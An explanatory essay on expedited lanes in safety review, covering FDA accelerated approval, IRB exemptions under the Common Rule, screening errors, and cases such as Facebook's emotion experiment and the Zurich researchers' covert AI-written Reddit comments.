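# What Goes Wrong When Safety Review Offers an Expedited Lane

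## What an expedited lane is and how a hazard gets through it

A safety review is an assessment that can stop a product or activity, such as a new drug, a pesticide or an experiment on people, before it goes on sale or begins. A government agency, an ethics board or a department of the company that made the product may carry it out. Many safety reviews sort cases as they arrive. Some cases enter an expedited lane, which is faster, needs less evidence or skips review, and the others get full review. The screening criterion determines which way a case goes. It may be a number, such as the price of a company, a category, such as a type of study, or an official's judgment, such as that a drug looks promising. Since 2023, developers and governments have begun to sort frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, in much the same way.

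Medicine's older word for such sorting is triage, from the French *trier*, to sort. Army surgeons practised it on the wounded long before American hospitals adopted it in the 1950s and 1960s. *Exploring the concept and structure of obstetric triage* repeats three conditions for using the word in emergency care: resources are at least moderately scarce, a professional examines each patient, and a set of criteria is used to turn the examination into a priority. Expedited lanes also have scarce resources and set criteria, but they often omit the examination because many screening criteria rely on facts that the applicant supplies.

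### Four designs

The mildest kind of expedited lane only shortens the wait. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a drug before companies can market it, aims to act on a priority application within 6 months instead of 10. A drug qualifies if it would be a significant improvement in treating, diagnosing or preventing a serious condition. According to the FDA's *Priority Review*, the designation does not change the scientific standard for approval or the quality of evidence the agency requires.

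Other lanes accept less evidence at first and require the rest later. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can grant a pesticide a conditional registration while some of the required data are missing. The company may sell the product but must supply the data within a set time, according to *Pesticides* (2013), a report by the congressional auditor, GAO. Accelerated approval similarly lets some drugs onto the US market on early signs of benefit, with further evidence required later.

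An expedited lane may also assign the case to a lighter form of review, by one official instead of a committee, by a contractor, or by the applicant's own staff. *Really responsive risk-based regulation* (Black and Baldwin, 2010) describes how Britain's financial regulator of the time required firms to assess for themselves whether they treated customers fairly. Firms used customer satisfaction surveys. The regulator objected that investment products are hard to understand, so customers can be satisfied with one that does not suit them. The firms cared whether customers would come back, and could see no difference between suitability and satisfaction. Regulators can also misjudge how well firms police themselves. Some reviewed old assessments and found that their supervisors had overrated firms' management and controls by about 30%.

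Finally, some lanes involve no review at all. US rules on research with people exempt certain categories of study from most ethics-board requirements. Merger control has a similar lane, though it protects competition rather than health. In 2019, a company could buy another for less than $90 million without notifying the US antitrust agencies. Chicago Booth's *Big fish eating smaller fish* points out that a merger between the only two dialysis clinics in a town might be worth only a few million dollars and would still create a monopoly.

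Lanes also differ in why they admit a case. Drugs get priority review because patients may need them soon, and they can be just as dangerous as drugs outside that lane. The merger threshold lets small deals through because they look harmless. Only the second kind of lane depends on a prediction about danger, which can turn out to be false.

### The case for having a lane

Black and Baldwin start from the fact that no regulator can enforce every rule in every firm at every moment. Regulators have therefore always selected what to enforce, with or without a written framework, but a framework makes the selection explicit. In The Regulatory Review's *Risk-Based Regulatory Regimes*, Julia Black recalled a legal services regulator that examined its own inspections and found that staff spent most of the summer months visiting firms by the seaside.

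Spreading scrutiny evenly can prevent less harm than targeting it. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) once chose some of the workplaces it inspected at random, and *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used that programme to estimate the effect of an inspection. On average, an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%. OSHA could have averted up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where inspections would prevent the most. Inspecting those where the most injuries were likely would have averted almost as many as that.

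Those two targets can differ. Black and Baldwin imagine a well-run firm, Millco, where £5,000 of enforcement removes 60 of 80 units of risk, and a chaotic one, Scatterco, where the same amount removes 20 of 90. A regulator that chooses the firm with the highest risk score picks Scatterco and removes a third as much risk as it would at Millco. In OSHA's case the gap between the two targets turned out to be small, which is encouraging for anyone whose screen measures only how dangerous a case is.

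Delay also harms people. The British RECOVERY trial of Covid-19 treatments began recruiting nine days after its organisers submitted the protocol, and in less than three months it had shown that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths among patients on oxygen or ventilators. Knowlson and Torgerson (2020), in *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality*, estimate that this speed saved at least 200 lives in British hospitals in the first month after the announcement. Their estimate is generous in assuming that every hospital adopted the drug at once, but it leaves out lives saved in other countries. Expediting the start of a good study is very different from expediting permission to use a drug. RECOVERY gathered strong evidence quickly by enrolling 11,303 patients in 81 days, and it found no benefit from hydroxychloroquine, which the FDA had authorised for emergency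 use on little robust evidence.

The best-known estimate for drugs in general concerns a 1992 law under which companies pay the FDA fees and the agency commits to review deadlines. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, put the gain from quicker access at the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years, and the loss from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons at no more than about 56,000. The published version, *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2007), lowered the bottom of the range to 140,000. It describes the loss as an extreme upper bound because the calculation attributes every withdrawal to the law. But the bound depends on an accurate count of injuries, and a large undercount for one widely prescribed drug could make the loss exceed the gain.

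There is also evidence that an expedited lane can pick out the cases that deserve it. In *Association between FDA and EMA expedited approval programs and therapeutic value*, Hwang, Ross and colleagues (2020) looked up how five independent bodies in Europe and Canada had rated 267 drugs that the FDA approved between 2007 and 2017. At least one body gave a high rating to 45% of the drugs from the FDA's expedited programmes, against 13% of the others. The expedited programmes included 82% of all the highly rated drugs, but they were much worse at keeping the rest out, as 84 of the 153 expedited drugs got no high rating.

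The argument for an expedited lane holds even if some hazards enter it, as long as reviewers spend the hours they save on the cases most likely to do harm. If an agency or company instead uses the saved time to cut staff or issue more approvals per year, much of the argument is lost.

### The two sorting errors

In emergency medicine, undertriage means rating a patient as less urgent than they are, and overtriage means rating them as more urgent. In a safety review, undertriage corresponds to a missed hazard, a dangerous case that the screening criterion sends to the expedited lane. Overtriage corresponds to sending a harmless case to full review, which takes up reviewers' time and keeps the applicant waiting.

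Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, found that nurses undertriaged 3.3% of 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Californian emergency departments and overtriaged 28.9%. Most people who come to an emergency department are not critically ill, and triage identified only 66% of the patients who were. The error rate across all cases can therefore be low even when triage misses a third of the serious ones.

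A stricter screen reduces undertriage but produces more overtriage. *What every intensivist should know about intensive care unit admission criteria* reports that the US Society of Critical Care Medicine would rather admit some patients who do not need an intensive care bed than turn away some who do. This preference holds only until the extra patients overwhelm the unit.

### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 submissions arrive for review. Forty carry a kind of hazard that reviewers have seen before, and ten carry a new kind. The screen sends 90% of the submissions with known hazards to full review, but only 10% of those with new hazards. It also sends 10% of the harmless submissions there by mistake.

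| | Submitted | Full review | Expedited lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known kind of hazard | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| New kind of hazard | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| No hazard | 950 | 95 | 855 |
| Total | 1,000 | 132 | 868 |

Of the 13 hazards in the lane, 9 (69%) are of new kinds, compared with 20% of all hazards on arrival.

By most measures this screen does well. Hazardous submissions make up 5% of the total but only 1.5% of the lane. The lane also gives reviewers more time for the riskier cases. If they have 2,000 working days and treat everything alike, each submission gets two days. If they spend half a day on each case in the lane, they have nearly twelve days for each of the 132 in full review, where more than a quarter of the cases are dangerous. But the screen only helps with hazards of known kinds. A submission with a new kind of hazard has a one-in-ten chance of full review, the same as a harmless one.

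The assumption that drives the result is the gap between the two detection rates. The ratio of new to known hazards in the lane equals their ratio on arrival multiplied by the ratio of the rates at which the screen misses them:

(10 ÷ 40) × (90% ÷ 10%) = 2.25, or 9 new hazards for every 4 known ones.

If the screen caught known and new hazards at the same rate, the share of hazards that are new would be the same in the lane as before screening. At a rate of 90%, 4 known hazards and 1 new one would remain in the lane, so the new share would stay at 20%. The rates could match if new hazards shared a feature with old ones that the criterion measures, such as a high dose or a large number of people exposed. They could also match if the rule sent anything unfamiliar to full review, but the queue would then grow, mostly with harmless cases.

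The 69% indicates where to look for hazards, but it is a poor measure of how much danger there is. If a screen caught every known hazard, the lane would be safer, yet new hazards would make up 100% of those still getting through. The example also assumes that full review would recognise a new hazard. If it would not, the nine new hazards would get through full review too, and the lane would not be the cause.

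A regulator can check the lane by pulling out some cases at random. The Hampton Review, a 2005 study of inspection for the British government, recommended a small amount of random inspection for this purpose. Black and Baldwin add that it works only if inspectors set aside the usual risk framework during these checks. A small sample can also miss new hazards. In the example, a random 5% of the lane is about 43 cases, which would contain fewer than 0.5 new hazards on average. A regulator could run that check for a year, find nothing and conclude that the lane had no new hazards.

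Merger control is a real example of a screen with this kind of blind spot. For mid-priced deals, the duty to notify depends partly on the target company's sales or the assets on its balance sheet. US accounting rules exclude from the balance sheet nearly all patents, brands and research that a company has developed itself. Kepler, McClure and Stewart (2024), in *Competition Enforcement and Accounting for Intangible Capital*, calculate that counting such assets would require companies to notify the agencies of about 263 more deals a year, more than half of them between competitors. In pharmaceuticals, the unreported deals were over three times as likely as the reported ones to combine overlapping drug projects. The criterion has not changed, but acquired intangible assets are now worth eight times as much as acquired tangible ones.

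### Three ways a lane fails

Criteria written from past harms are one source of failure. Officials become committed to risk indicators drawn from history because following them is the safest course for each official, a condition Black and Baldwin call "model myopia". Applicants may also shape a case to fit the lane. Kepler and colleagues found a sign of this after accounting standard-setters announced that leases would soon count on balance sheets, which would make more deals reportable. The share of deals that went unreported rose by 50% before the change took effect. Follow-up duties also lapse. In 2013 GAO found that the EPA could not reliably track whether companies had submitted the required data on conditionally registered pesticides, so a product could stay on sale for years without them. The EPA's own count, relayed in AgroPages' *U.S. EPA Updated Conditional Pesticide Registration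 Web Page* (2014), showed that the vast majority had submitted the data. By June 2024 the agency had an automated tracking system and had stopped using conditional registration for new active ingredients.

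## Research on people that skips ethics review, 1981 to 2026

For 45 years, US rules have let some research on people go ahead without an ethics board's approval. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) created these exemptions in January 1981, in its regulations for research it funded. Fifteen other federal departments and agencies adopted the core of those regulations in 1991, and that core has been called the Common Rule ever since. The rule relies on institutional review boards (IRBs), the ethics committees of universities, hospitals and other research institutions. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) requires each board to have at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other link to the institution.

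### How a study is sorted

The rule covers a study only if a federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates it, though many universities apply the same procedures to all their research. The study must also involve human subjects, meaning living people whom the researchers interact with to gather information about them, or whose identifiable private information the researchers use. Information is identifiable if the researcher knows or can readily work out whose it is, so the rule usually does not cover a study of medical records that reach the researcher without names.

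A covered study is exempt if everything it does with people fits one or more of the categories in the regulation. These categories include normal teaching methods, surveys, interviews, observation of public behaviour, taste tests and many uses of existing data.

If a study is not exempt, the type of review it gets depends on whether it carries more than minimal risk. Minimal risk means that the harm or discomfort is no more likely and no more severe than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. A minimal-risk study can get expedited review if its methods appear on a list that HHS publishes. The board's chair, or one or more experienced members chosen by the chair, then reviews it without a meeting. They can approve the study or demand changes, but only the full board can reject it. To make a decision, the full board must meet with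 a majority of its members present, and it must normally review the study again at least once a year.

| Route | Which studies take it | Who looks at them |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt | Those that fit a category | Usually IRB staff, who confirm the category |
| Exempt with limited IRB review | Some that record identifiable information | One IRB member, mainly for privacy |
| IRB expedited review | Minimal-risk studies on HHS's list, and minor changes to approved studies | One or more experienced IRB members |
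| Full board | All others | A majority of the board, at a meeting |

The rule's paperwork favours the lighter routes, because reviewers have to explain only a decision to depart from them. A reviewer who thinks that a study on HHS's list carries more than minimal risk must record the reason. So must a board that wants to keep checking a study every year when the rule no longer requires it.

### Why the exempt categories exist

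During the 1970s, social scientists complained that review boards created to judge medical experiments were also judging questionnaires and conversations. In 1981, HHS responded by exempting broad categories of research that it believed normally carried little or no risk.

Under the 1981 text, a survey needed board review only if its records identified people, a leak could cause them legal trouble or harm their finances or employment, and the questions concerned sensitive behaviour (illegal conduct, drug use, alcohol or sex). In 1991 the agencies dropped the third condition and added damage to reputation to the second, so more surveys needed review. Both versions covered only harm from leaked answers, not harm from the survey itself, such as distress to the people answering it.

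The regulation does not specify who decides whether a study fits an exempt category. The federal Office for Human Research Protections, which oversees institutional review boards (IRBs), recommends that researchers not decide for themselves because they have a conflict of interest. Georgetown University's *Exempt Research* cites that advice and leaves the decision to IRB staff. At such a university, researchers with an "exempt" study must still apply, fill in a form and wait for a decision. The University of Rochester's *Exempt Status Determination* (2024) goes further and reserves the board's right to refuse an exemption whenever it is concerned about participants' welfare.

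### The revision of 2018 and 2019

The Common Rule hardly changed between 1991 and 2017. In that time, health research came to rely more on stored data and biological samples and less on direct contact with people, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). In January 2017, HHS and the other agencies published a revised rule that widened the exempt categories in several ways. Institutions had to comply by 21 January 2019.

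One new category covers benign behavioural interventions, meaning mild experiments on how adults think or act. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless and not physically invasive. It must also be unlikely to have a lasting bad effect, and the researcher must have no reason to think that people will find it offensive or embarrassing. The regulation's examples are playing an online game, solving puzzles in a noisy room and dividing a small sum of money with someone else. Participants must agree beforehand to take part and, if the researchers plan to deceive them, to being misled.

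The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), a panel of outside experts, worked through some borderline cases in guidance that HHS (2017) posted. A study in which students browse a social network and then attempt an unsolvable puzzle can be exempt, but one in which they use a simulated dating app that always ends in rejection cannot, even if they agreed to some deception, because many would feel humiliated. The committee also refused to exempt a study that played music every night for two weeks in the rooms of nursing-home patients who had agreed to it. It considered the music benign, but the study still needed review because the exemption covers only "brief" interventions, which the committee took to mean a few hours at most on a single day.

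Under the 1991 text, a survey needed review if it recorded who people were and a leak could harm them. Since the revision, such a survey of adults can be exempt after limited IRB review, in which a board member checks that the researchers have adequate arrangements to protect privacy and confidentiality. The member does not have to consider the other usual questions, such as whether the risks are reasonable in relation to the benefits.

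Reusing data also became easier. The old exemption covered only records that already existed when the researcher proposed the study. The new one dropped that limit and added identifiable health data whose use federal medical privacy law already regulates. Two further categories let researchers store and reuse identifiable data or samples if people have given broad consent, a general permission for kinds of future research not yet planned in detail. In January 2024, however, Rochester was not using either broad-consent category because the federal government had given no guidance on them.

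The agencies had also proposed in 2015 a class of "excluded" activities that the rule would not cover at all. They dropped the idea, but the Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) explains that most of those activities ended up either exempt or outside the definition of research.

### The self-service decision tool

The 2015 proposal included a web-based tool that would determine whether a study was exempt. A researcher would answer its questions and get a decision without waiting for the board. The final rule did not require such a tool, partly because none was in wide use.

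The Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of 10 federal agencies and 154 institutions that receive their grants, was already piloting a tool it had built from OHRP's own decision charts. The developers describe the results in the Association for Psychological Science's *Using an Automated Wizard to Process Minimal-Risk Research*. Researchers at 10 universities entered 542 studies, which took them less than 15 minutes on average, and each university's IRB judged the same studies independently. The tool set aside about 30% of the studies because they involved children, prisoners, a researcher's own students or something else that called for a closer look. It flagged another 120 because the answers suggested that researchers had trouble with the official definitions of "research" and "human subjects". The remaining 264 studies, a little under half, went all the way through, and the tool's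 decision matched the IRB's in 81% of them.

The developers suggest that agreement might have been as high as 94%. To get this figure, they exclude at least 10 disagreements in which the university's policy was stricter than the federal rule, and up to 23 in which the researcher had misunderstood the categories. The first exclusion is fair and alone raises agreement to about 85%. The second is harder to accept, because a self-service tool would act on the researcher's misunderstanding. An agreement rate also counts missed hazards and harmless studies held back as the same kind of error.

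The tool's most important fault was that it did not adequately screen for sensitive information, such as reports of crime or drug use, in studies that could identify people. HHS had already included both topics in its 1981 text. The developers added questions about crime, drug use, mental illness, immigration status and personal finances. They also restricted the tool to surveys, interviews, classroom research and the reuse of data. The new version sends a study to the IRB if it combines any of these sensitive topics with identifying information. It also records the studies that researchers clear for themselves, so boards can audit them.

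### Data without names

Much research skips ethics review because names have been removed from the data, so it matters whether removing them really hides people's identities. In 2013 Melissa Gymrek, Yaniv Erlich and colleagues tested this on human genomes in *Identifying Personal Genomes by Surname Inference*. Men inherit the Y chromosome from their fathers, and in many countries their surname too. The team read Y-chromosome markers from men's anonymous public genomes and looked them up in free genealogy databases, where amateurs had posted their own markers and surnames. They then used each man's likely surname, age and home state to search public records and family trees.

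The researchers estimated that the first step in identifying men from their genomes would recover the right surname for about 12% of white American men. Starting from a few men in a research collection of Utah families, they identified nearly 50 people, many of them relatives in the same family trees. The team withheld the names. Nobody knows how often others try the same thing with worse intentions. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) responded by moving the participants' ages out of the open part of the collection, but the legal criterion did not change. According to the Congressional Research Service in 2026, a genome sequence without a name or address attached still does not count as readily identifiable.

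The criterion has the same blind spot as the screen in the earlier worked example, but here a case's correct classification can also change after screening. A data set may be anonymous when a researcher obtains it and become identifiable five years later because somebody publishes a matching data set. The drafters of the 2018 rule foresaw this and required the agencies to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" within a year and then at least every four years, and to list technologies that can turn anonymous data into identifiable data. SACHRP's *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (October 2022) called the re-examination overdue.

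SACHRP had a wider complaint about AI and "big data", the analysis of very large collections of records. Researchers in these fields often use social media posts or medical records collected for another purpose. Such work usually qualifies for the exemption for reused data, which officials devised before this kind of research was common. The committee concluded that much AI research complies with the rule but may not protect people adequately. It accepted the exemptions in principle, because they weigh the benefit of new knowledge against people's control over their information. But people who write a post or see a doctor have seldom had a real chance to refuse this use of their data, and software can now infer things about them that they never disclosed.

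Sending this research to a board would help less than one might expect. SACHRP considered a hypothetical AI study that didn't qualify for any exemption. The study would probably count as minimal risk, because the collection and use of personal data have become an ordinary part of life. It would then qualify for expedited review, and the board would very likely waive consent because asking everyone in a huge data set is impracticable. Minimal risk is defined by comparison with daily life, so the amount of surveillance that counts as minimal risk grows as people come to live with more of it.

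The most important harms SACHRP had in mind fall on groups. An algorithm trained on biased records may lead hospitals or employers to treat a whole community worse, including people whose data nobody used. Under the Common Rule, boards are not supposed to count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks, and SACHRP thought most boards would read this as excluding group harms. Full review has the same gap, so the exempt categories are not the cause.

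### Facebook's experiment on emotions

Identifiability also determined what happened to the best-known social media experiment of the 2010s. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported that Facebook had altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week in January 2012, showing some users fewer of their friends' positive posts and others fewer negative ones. The researchers counted the emotional words in users' own posts and found that people who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand. Nobody had asked the users to take part. The researchers relied on the data policy that users accept when they open an account.

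Jeffrey Hancock was a professor at Cornell University, so Cornell's IRB had to consider whether the project required its review. The board decided that it did not, because Hancock was not directly engaged in research on human subjects. Facebook had carried out the experiment independently, and he had seen only results, never data about identifiable individuals. As a private company running its own study, Facebook had no duty to follow the Common Rule.

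The study fell outside the review system because of who ran it and what the professor could see, so it did not go through an exempt category. As a result, no board had to ask whether a week of gloomier posts was a minimal risk for a user with depression. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that Facebook defended the experiment's purpose but later admitted that it had gone about it the wrong way.

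An IRB might well have allowed Facebook's experiment. It can waive consent if a study carries minimal risk, does not harm people's rights or welfare and would be impracticable without the waiver. Michelle Meyer, an American bioethicist, argued at the time that a board could properly have approved the experiment on those terms. The measured effect was tiny, and Facebook was already changing what its users saw for commercial reasons. But that effect was an average across hundreds of thousands of people, so it is little evidence of how the experiment affected the few who may have been vulnerable. A board could also have asked Facebook to tell users afterwards.

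### AI-written comments on Reddit

A decade later, a group linked to the University of Zurich ran an experiment on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers' accounts posted AI-written comments, 1,783 of them according to The Decoder. The forum's users, its volunteer moderators and Reddit did not know about the experiment, and the forum's rules banned AI bots.

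Some of the bots claimed identities that would lend weight to their arguments. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* lists a rape survivor, someone who worked with trauma patients and a Black opponent of the Black Lives Matter movement. A separate AI model read users' posting histories and guessed their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics so that the bots could tailor their replies. The researchers falsely told this model that the users had given informed consent, and instructed it not to worry about ethics or privacy. According to Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the researchers found the AI three to six times as successful as people at changing minds. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person or a program* objects that the team had no controls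 for other bots, trolls or deleted posts.

In April 2024, the lead researcher presented the plan to the ethics committee of the University of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences as one of four studies, the only one with AI bots. The committee called it "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The university told 404 Media that such advice is not legally binding. Pursuit reports that the committee had considered arguments based on values, and that the team switched to personalised ones without seeking new approval.

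The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. The university at first stood by the committee's approval but said it had warned the lead researcher, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The researchers apologised and decided not to publish. The committee said it would review studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments of this kind. The university later told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that the researchers were responsible. This account is hard to reconcile with the university's earlier statement that it had warned the lead researcher. Zurich's data protection commissioner said her office could not tell whether the university or private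 individuals had done the research.

This study would not have qualified for exemption under the US rules. The category for surveys, interviews and observation does not cover an experiment that tries to change people's minds. The category for benign behavioural interventions requires people to agree in advance both to take part and to any deception, and the Reddit users had agreed to neither. A four-month study that argues about sexual violence would also be hard to classify as brief and inoffensive. Only the profiling might have qualified by itself, because the exemption for reused data covers identifiable information that is publicly available, and Reddit posts are public. That would not have exempted the whole study, since every part of an exempt study must fit a category.

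It is less certain what a US board would have done next. If the protocol had described polite arguments about housing costs, a single reviewer might have judged the risk minimal and waived consent. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, told Horizons she would have demanded the moderators' permission and a debriefing that let users withdraw their data. She thought the trauma therapist persona would probably have ruled out a low-risk rating, but admitted she might not have foreseen the AI adopting it.

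A US board could at least have refused the study, insisted on its conditions or suspended the work. Researchers under the Common Rule must also get approval before they change an approved study. But the rule doesn't cover everyone, and an American who had left a university and worked without federal money could have run the experiment outside it, much as Facebook did. A better screening criterion would have made no difference in Zurich, because the committee had already spotted a difficult case and given sensible advice, which the researchers did not follow.

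### The complaint that boards review too much

Many scholars think the system errs in the other direction, by reviewing too much. Norman Fost and Robert Levine wrote in 2007 of the "dysregulation" of research on people. In 2006, C. K. Gunsalus and colleagues had complained of "mission creep", the spread of review into work it was never meant to cover. They argue that boards apply procedures designed for risky medical research to surveys and interviews, and that the hours spent on this make no one safer.

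There is good evidence that ethics review can take a lot of staff time. In *Impact of institutional review board practice variation on observational health services research*, Green, Lowery and colleagues (2006) report submitting one observational study to the boards of 43 clinics for US veterans. One board exempted it, 10 gave it expedited review, 31 sent it to the full board, and one rejected it as too risky. The paperwork alone, not counting the research itself, took about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months, or more than 100 hours per clinic.

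The study supports the critics' complaint about waste, but it is equally a problem for anyone who would rely on a bigger expedited lane. The boards gave four different answers about the same project, so they were not measuring risk consistently. According to Green and colleagues, the board that exempted the project was wrong because the project did not qualify.

Universities can partly address the complaint themselves. *Balancing act* describes a university that expanded its exempt categories and required reviews of minimal-risk studies every two years instead of every year. The changes affected 38% of the projects before its social and behavioural board. Judy Birk, an administrator there, argued that yearly reviews of such projects gave people no extra protection. The self-service pilot also found at least 10 studies on which a university had been stricter than the federal rule required.

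The critics' central claim, that exempt research almost never hurts anybody, is plausible for most surveys but hard to check. At Rochester, for example, exempt studies need no annual review, and researchers do not have to tell the board when they end. Harm comes to light mainly when the people affected complain, which they can do only if they know they were in a study. Much research on social media may not reach a board at all. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 survey of studies that used Reddit data, in which only 13.9% mentioned an ethics board or anything similar. Some of the others may have been reviewed even though the paper did not mention it. A university could settle part of the argument cheaply by randomly sampling its exempt studies each year and asking researchers and participants what happened.

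### The rules in 2026

The revised rule was still in force when the Congressional Research Service reviewed it in April 2026. The service listed two questions for Congress: whether the rule protects people well enough when developers use their identifiable information to build AI, and whether the definition of "identifiable" still works now that AI makes re-identification easier. The FDA has its own rules for studies of medical products, and its 2022 proposal to align them with the Common Rule was still not final.

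The bodies that would normally deal with such questions have shrunk or closed. HHS's *SACHRP Committee* records that the department terminated the committee on 31 March 2025. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, says OHRP has about 10 staff, compared with about 40 at full strength. That leaves few people to re-examine identifiability or write the guidance that universities such as Rochester were waiting for.

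NIH has taken up part of the problem through its own data policies. In December 2025 it proposed common rules on which research participants' data should be under controlled access, meaning researchers must apply to use them (NIH, 2025). It took comments until 18 March 2026. These controls would limit who can try to re-identify participants, whether or not the Common Rule treats the data as anonymous.

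## Drugs approved on early signs, 1987 to 1997

The FDA created the accelerated approval lane in 1992, after years of pressure from people with AIDS who could not wait for the usual proof of benefit. The lane relies on a prediction that a drug which improves a laboratory result or shrinks a tumour will also help patients live longer or feel better, whereas the ethics exemptions rely on a prediction that a study will do no harm.

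### Ordinary approval and the AIDS epidemic

A company normally tests a new drug on people in three phases. In phase 1, a small group takes it so researchers can look for side effects and find a tolerable dose. In phase 2, they look for signs of benefit in more patients, and in phase 3, they usually compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in larger trials. The law requires "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled studies that the drug works. In 1992 the FDA took this to mean at least two such studies, though it had sometimes accepted a single excellent one. Every drug carries some risk, so a drug counts as safe if its benefits outweigh its harms. In 1988 the whole process usually took three to seven years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Cuts Time Required to Approve Drugs*.

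The first HIV drug, AZT, reached approval much faster. The FDA (1995) recounts that a trial of about 300 people with AIDS began in February 1986 and stopped that September, when 19 patients on placebo and only one on AZT had died. The agency approved the drug in March 1987 after reviewing it for three and a half months. The researchers had counted deaths, so the agency did not have to guess what a laboratory result meant.

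Few other drugs followed. By the end of 1988, AIDS had killed more than 62,000 people in the United States, according to later government counts cited in Yandell's *Picking Up the Pace*. In October 1988, at least 1,000 activists tried to shut down the FDA's headquarters, and police arrested about 150. The activists wanted the agency to stop requiring placebo groups in AIDS trials and to release promising drugs sooner. Eight days after the protest, the FDA announced that it might let a company skip phase 3 if a drug for a life-threatening illness did well in early tests. Henry Waxman, who chaired the House subcommittee on health, warned that smaller and faster trials would identify only the drugs that were obviously helpful or obviously dangerous. He also pointed out that the agency had lost 800 of its 8,000 staff under President Reagan.

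The 1988 procedures did not settle what a shorter trial should measure. The FDA approved the next two HIV drugs, ddI in October 1991 and ddC in June 1992, based on their effect on CD4 cells, the white blood cells that HIV destroys. Harrington (1996), a member of the activist organisation Treatment Action Group, recalls that after eight weeks, patients who had switched from AZT to ddI had gained about 15 CD4 cells per cubic millimetre of blood, while the counts of those who stayed on AZT kept falling. He was unimpressed by the gain. The makers of both drugs had agreed before approval that the FDA could withdraw the drugs quickly if no benefit to patients emerged, and in December 1992 the agency made this arrangement a general rule.

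### The rule of 1992

FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biological Drug Product Regulations; Accelerated Approval* (1992) opened the expedited lane to drugs for serious or life-threatening illnesses that offered a meaningful advantage over existing treatment, such as helping patients who could not tolerate the usual drug. The company had to show an effect on a surrogate endpoint (a measurement that stands in for what patients care about) that was "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to them. An effect on an intermediate result, one that patients feel but that falls short of survival or irreversible harm, could also be enough. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Approval based on a surrogate endpoint* still had the same test in February 2026.

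The expedited lane allowed uncertainty about whether a change in the surrogate would help patients, but the FDA would not relax the standard for showing that the drug caused the change. One commenter on the draft suggested accepting a significance level of 0.15 or 0.20 for serious diseases, instead of the customary 0.05. The agency refused, saying that serious diseases are not uniquely hard to study.

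Drugs that act on a well-established surrogate, such as blood pressure, go through ordinary approval. The expedited lane is left with surrogates that nobody has yet validated, which officials have to judge case by case. Another commenter proposed six fixed criteria, including that patients whose surrogate improved most should also show the greatest clinical improvement. The FDA answered that nobody could know this about the first effective drug for a disease, which is the kind of drug the lane was meant for.

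After approval the company must run a confirmatory trial "with due diligence". The FDA expected this trial to be under way by the time of approval, because patients have little reason to risk getting a placebo once they can buy the drug, and doctors may think it unethical to ask them. If the trial shows no benefit, or the company fails to pursue it, the agency can withdraw the drug through a shorter procedure than usual. Companies must also send the agency their advertising in advance, because the evidence at approval is thin and the agency feared that exaggerated claims would lead to a drug being used by patients for whom the risk was not worth taking.

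The rule drew 54 sets of comments, some of which anticipated later problems. One commenter argued that an unvalidated surrogate is only a hypothesis, so approval would rest on belief. The FDA replied that the law requires proof of the effect claimed on the label, which in this case would be the effect on the surrogate. That may be legally sound, but patients do not take a drug to improve a laboratory result. The agency conceded that relying on a surrogate almost always adds uncertainty about whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks.

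Another commenter predicted that companies with a drug on the market would have little incentive to finish their trials, especially if early results looked bad, and proposed fixed deadlines, fines and a public list of late companies. The FDA declined. It expected "reasonable enthusiasm" for answering the open questions and thought its power to withdraw a drug was a sufficient penalty. Delayed trials later became one of the main complaints about the expedited lane. The agency also rejected the fear that surrogates would become the normal route to market, calling it groundless. It reasoned that most drugs treat symptoms or short illnesses, so their benefits show quickly.

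People often confuse accelerated approval with two other FDA programmes. Priority review, described earlier, shortens the agency's deadline. Fast track, which dates from 1997, gives a company more contact with the agency during development and lets it submit its application in parts. Neither changes the standard of evidence. One drug can use all three, and most accelerated drugs get priority review. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* reports that 83 of 102 uses of cancer drugs that went from accelerated to full approval had priority review.

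### When a surrogate can be trusted

A measurement that predicts how patients will fare may still be useless for judging a drug. In *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, the Seattle statistician Ross Prentice (1989) reserved the word "surrogate" for measurements that meet a further condition: a valid test of whether treatment affects the measurement is also a valid test of whether treatment affects the true outcome.

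He derived two working conditions. Write *T* for the true outcome (say, death), *S* for the surrogate and *Z* for the treatment a patient receives. Prentice used death rates over time, but lecture slides from the University of Washington give a simpler version in probabilities:

P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*)

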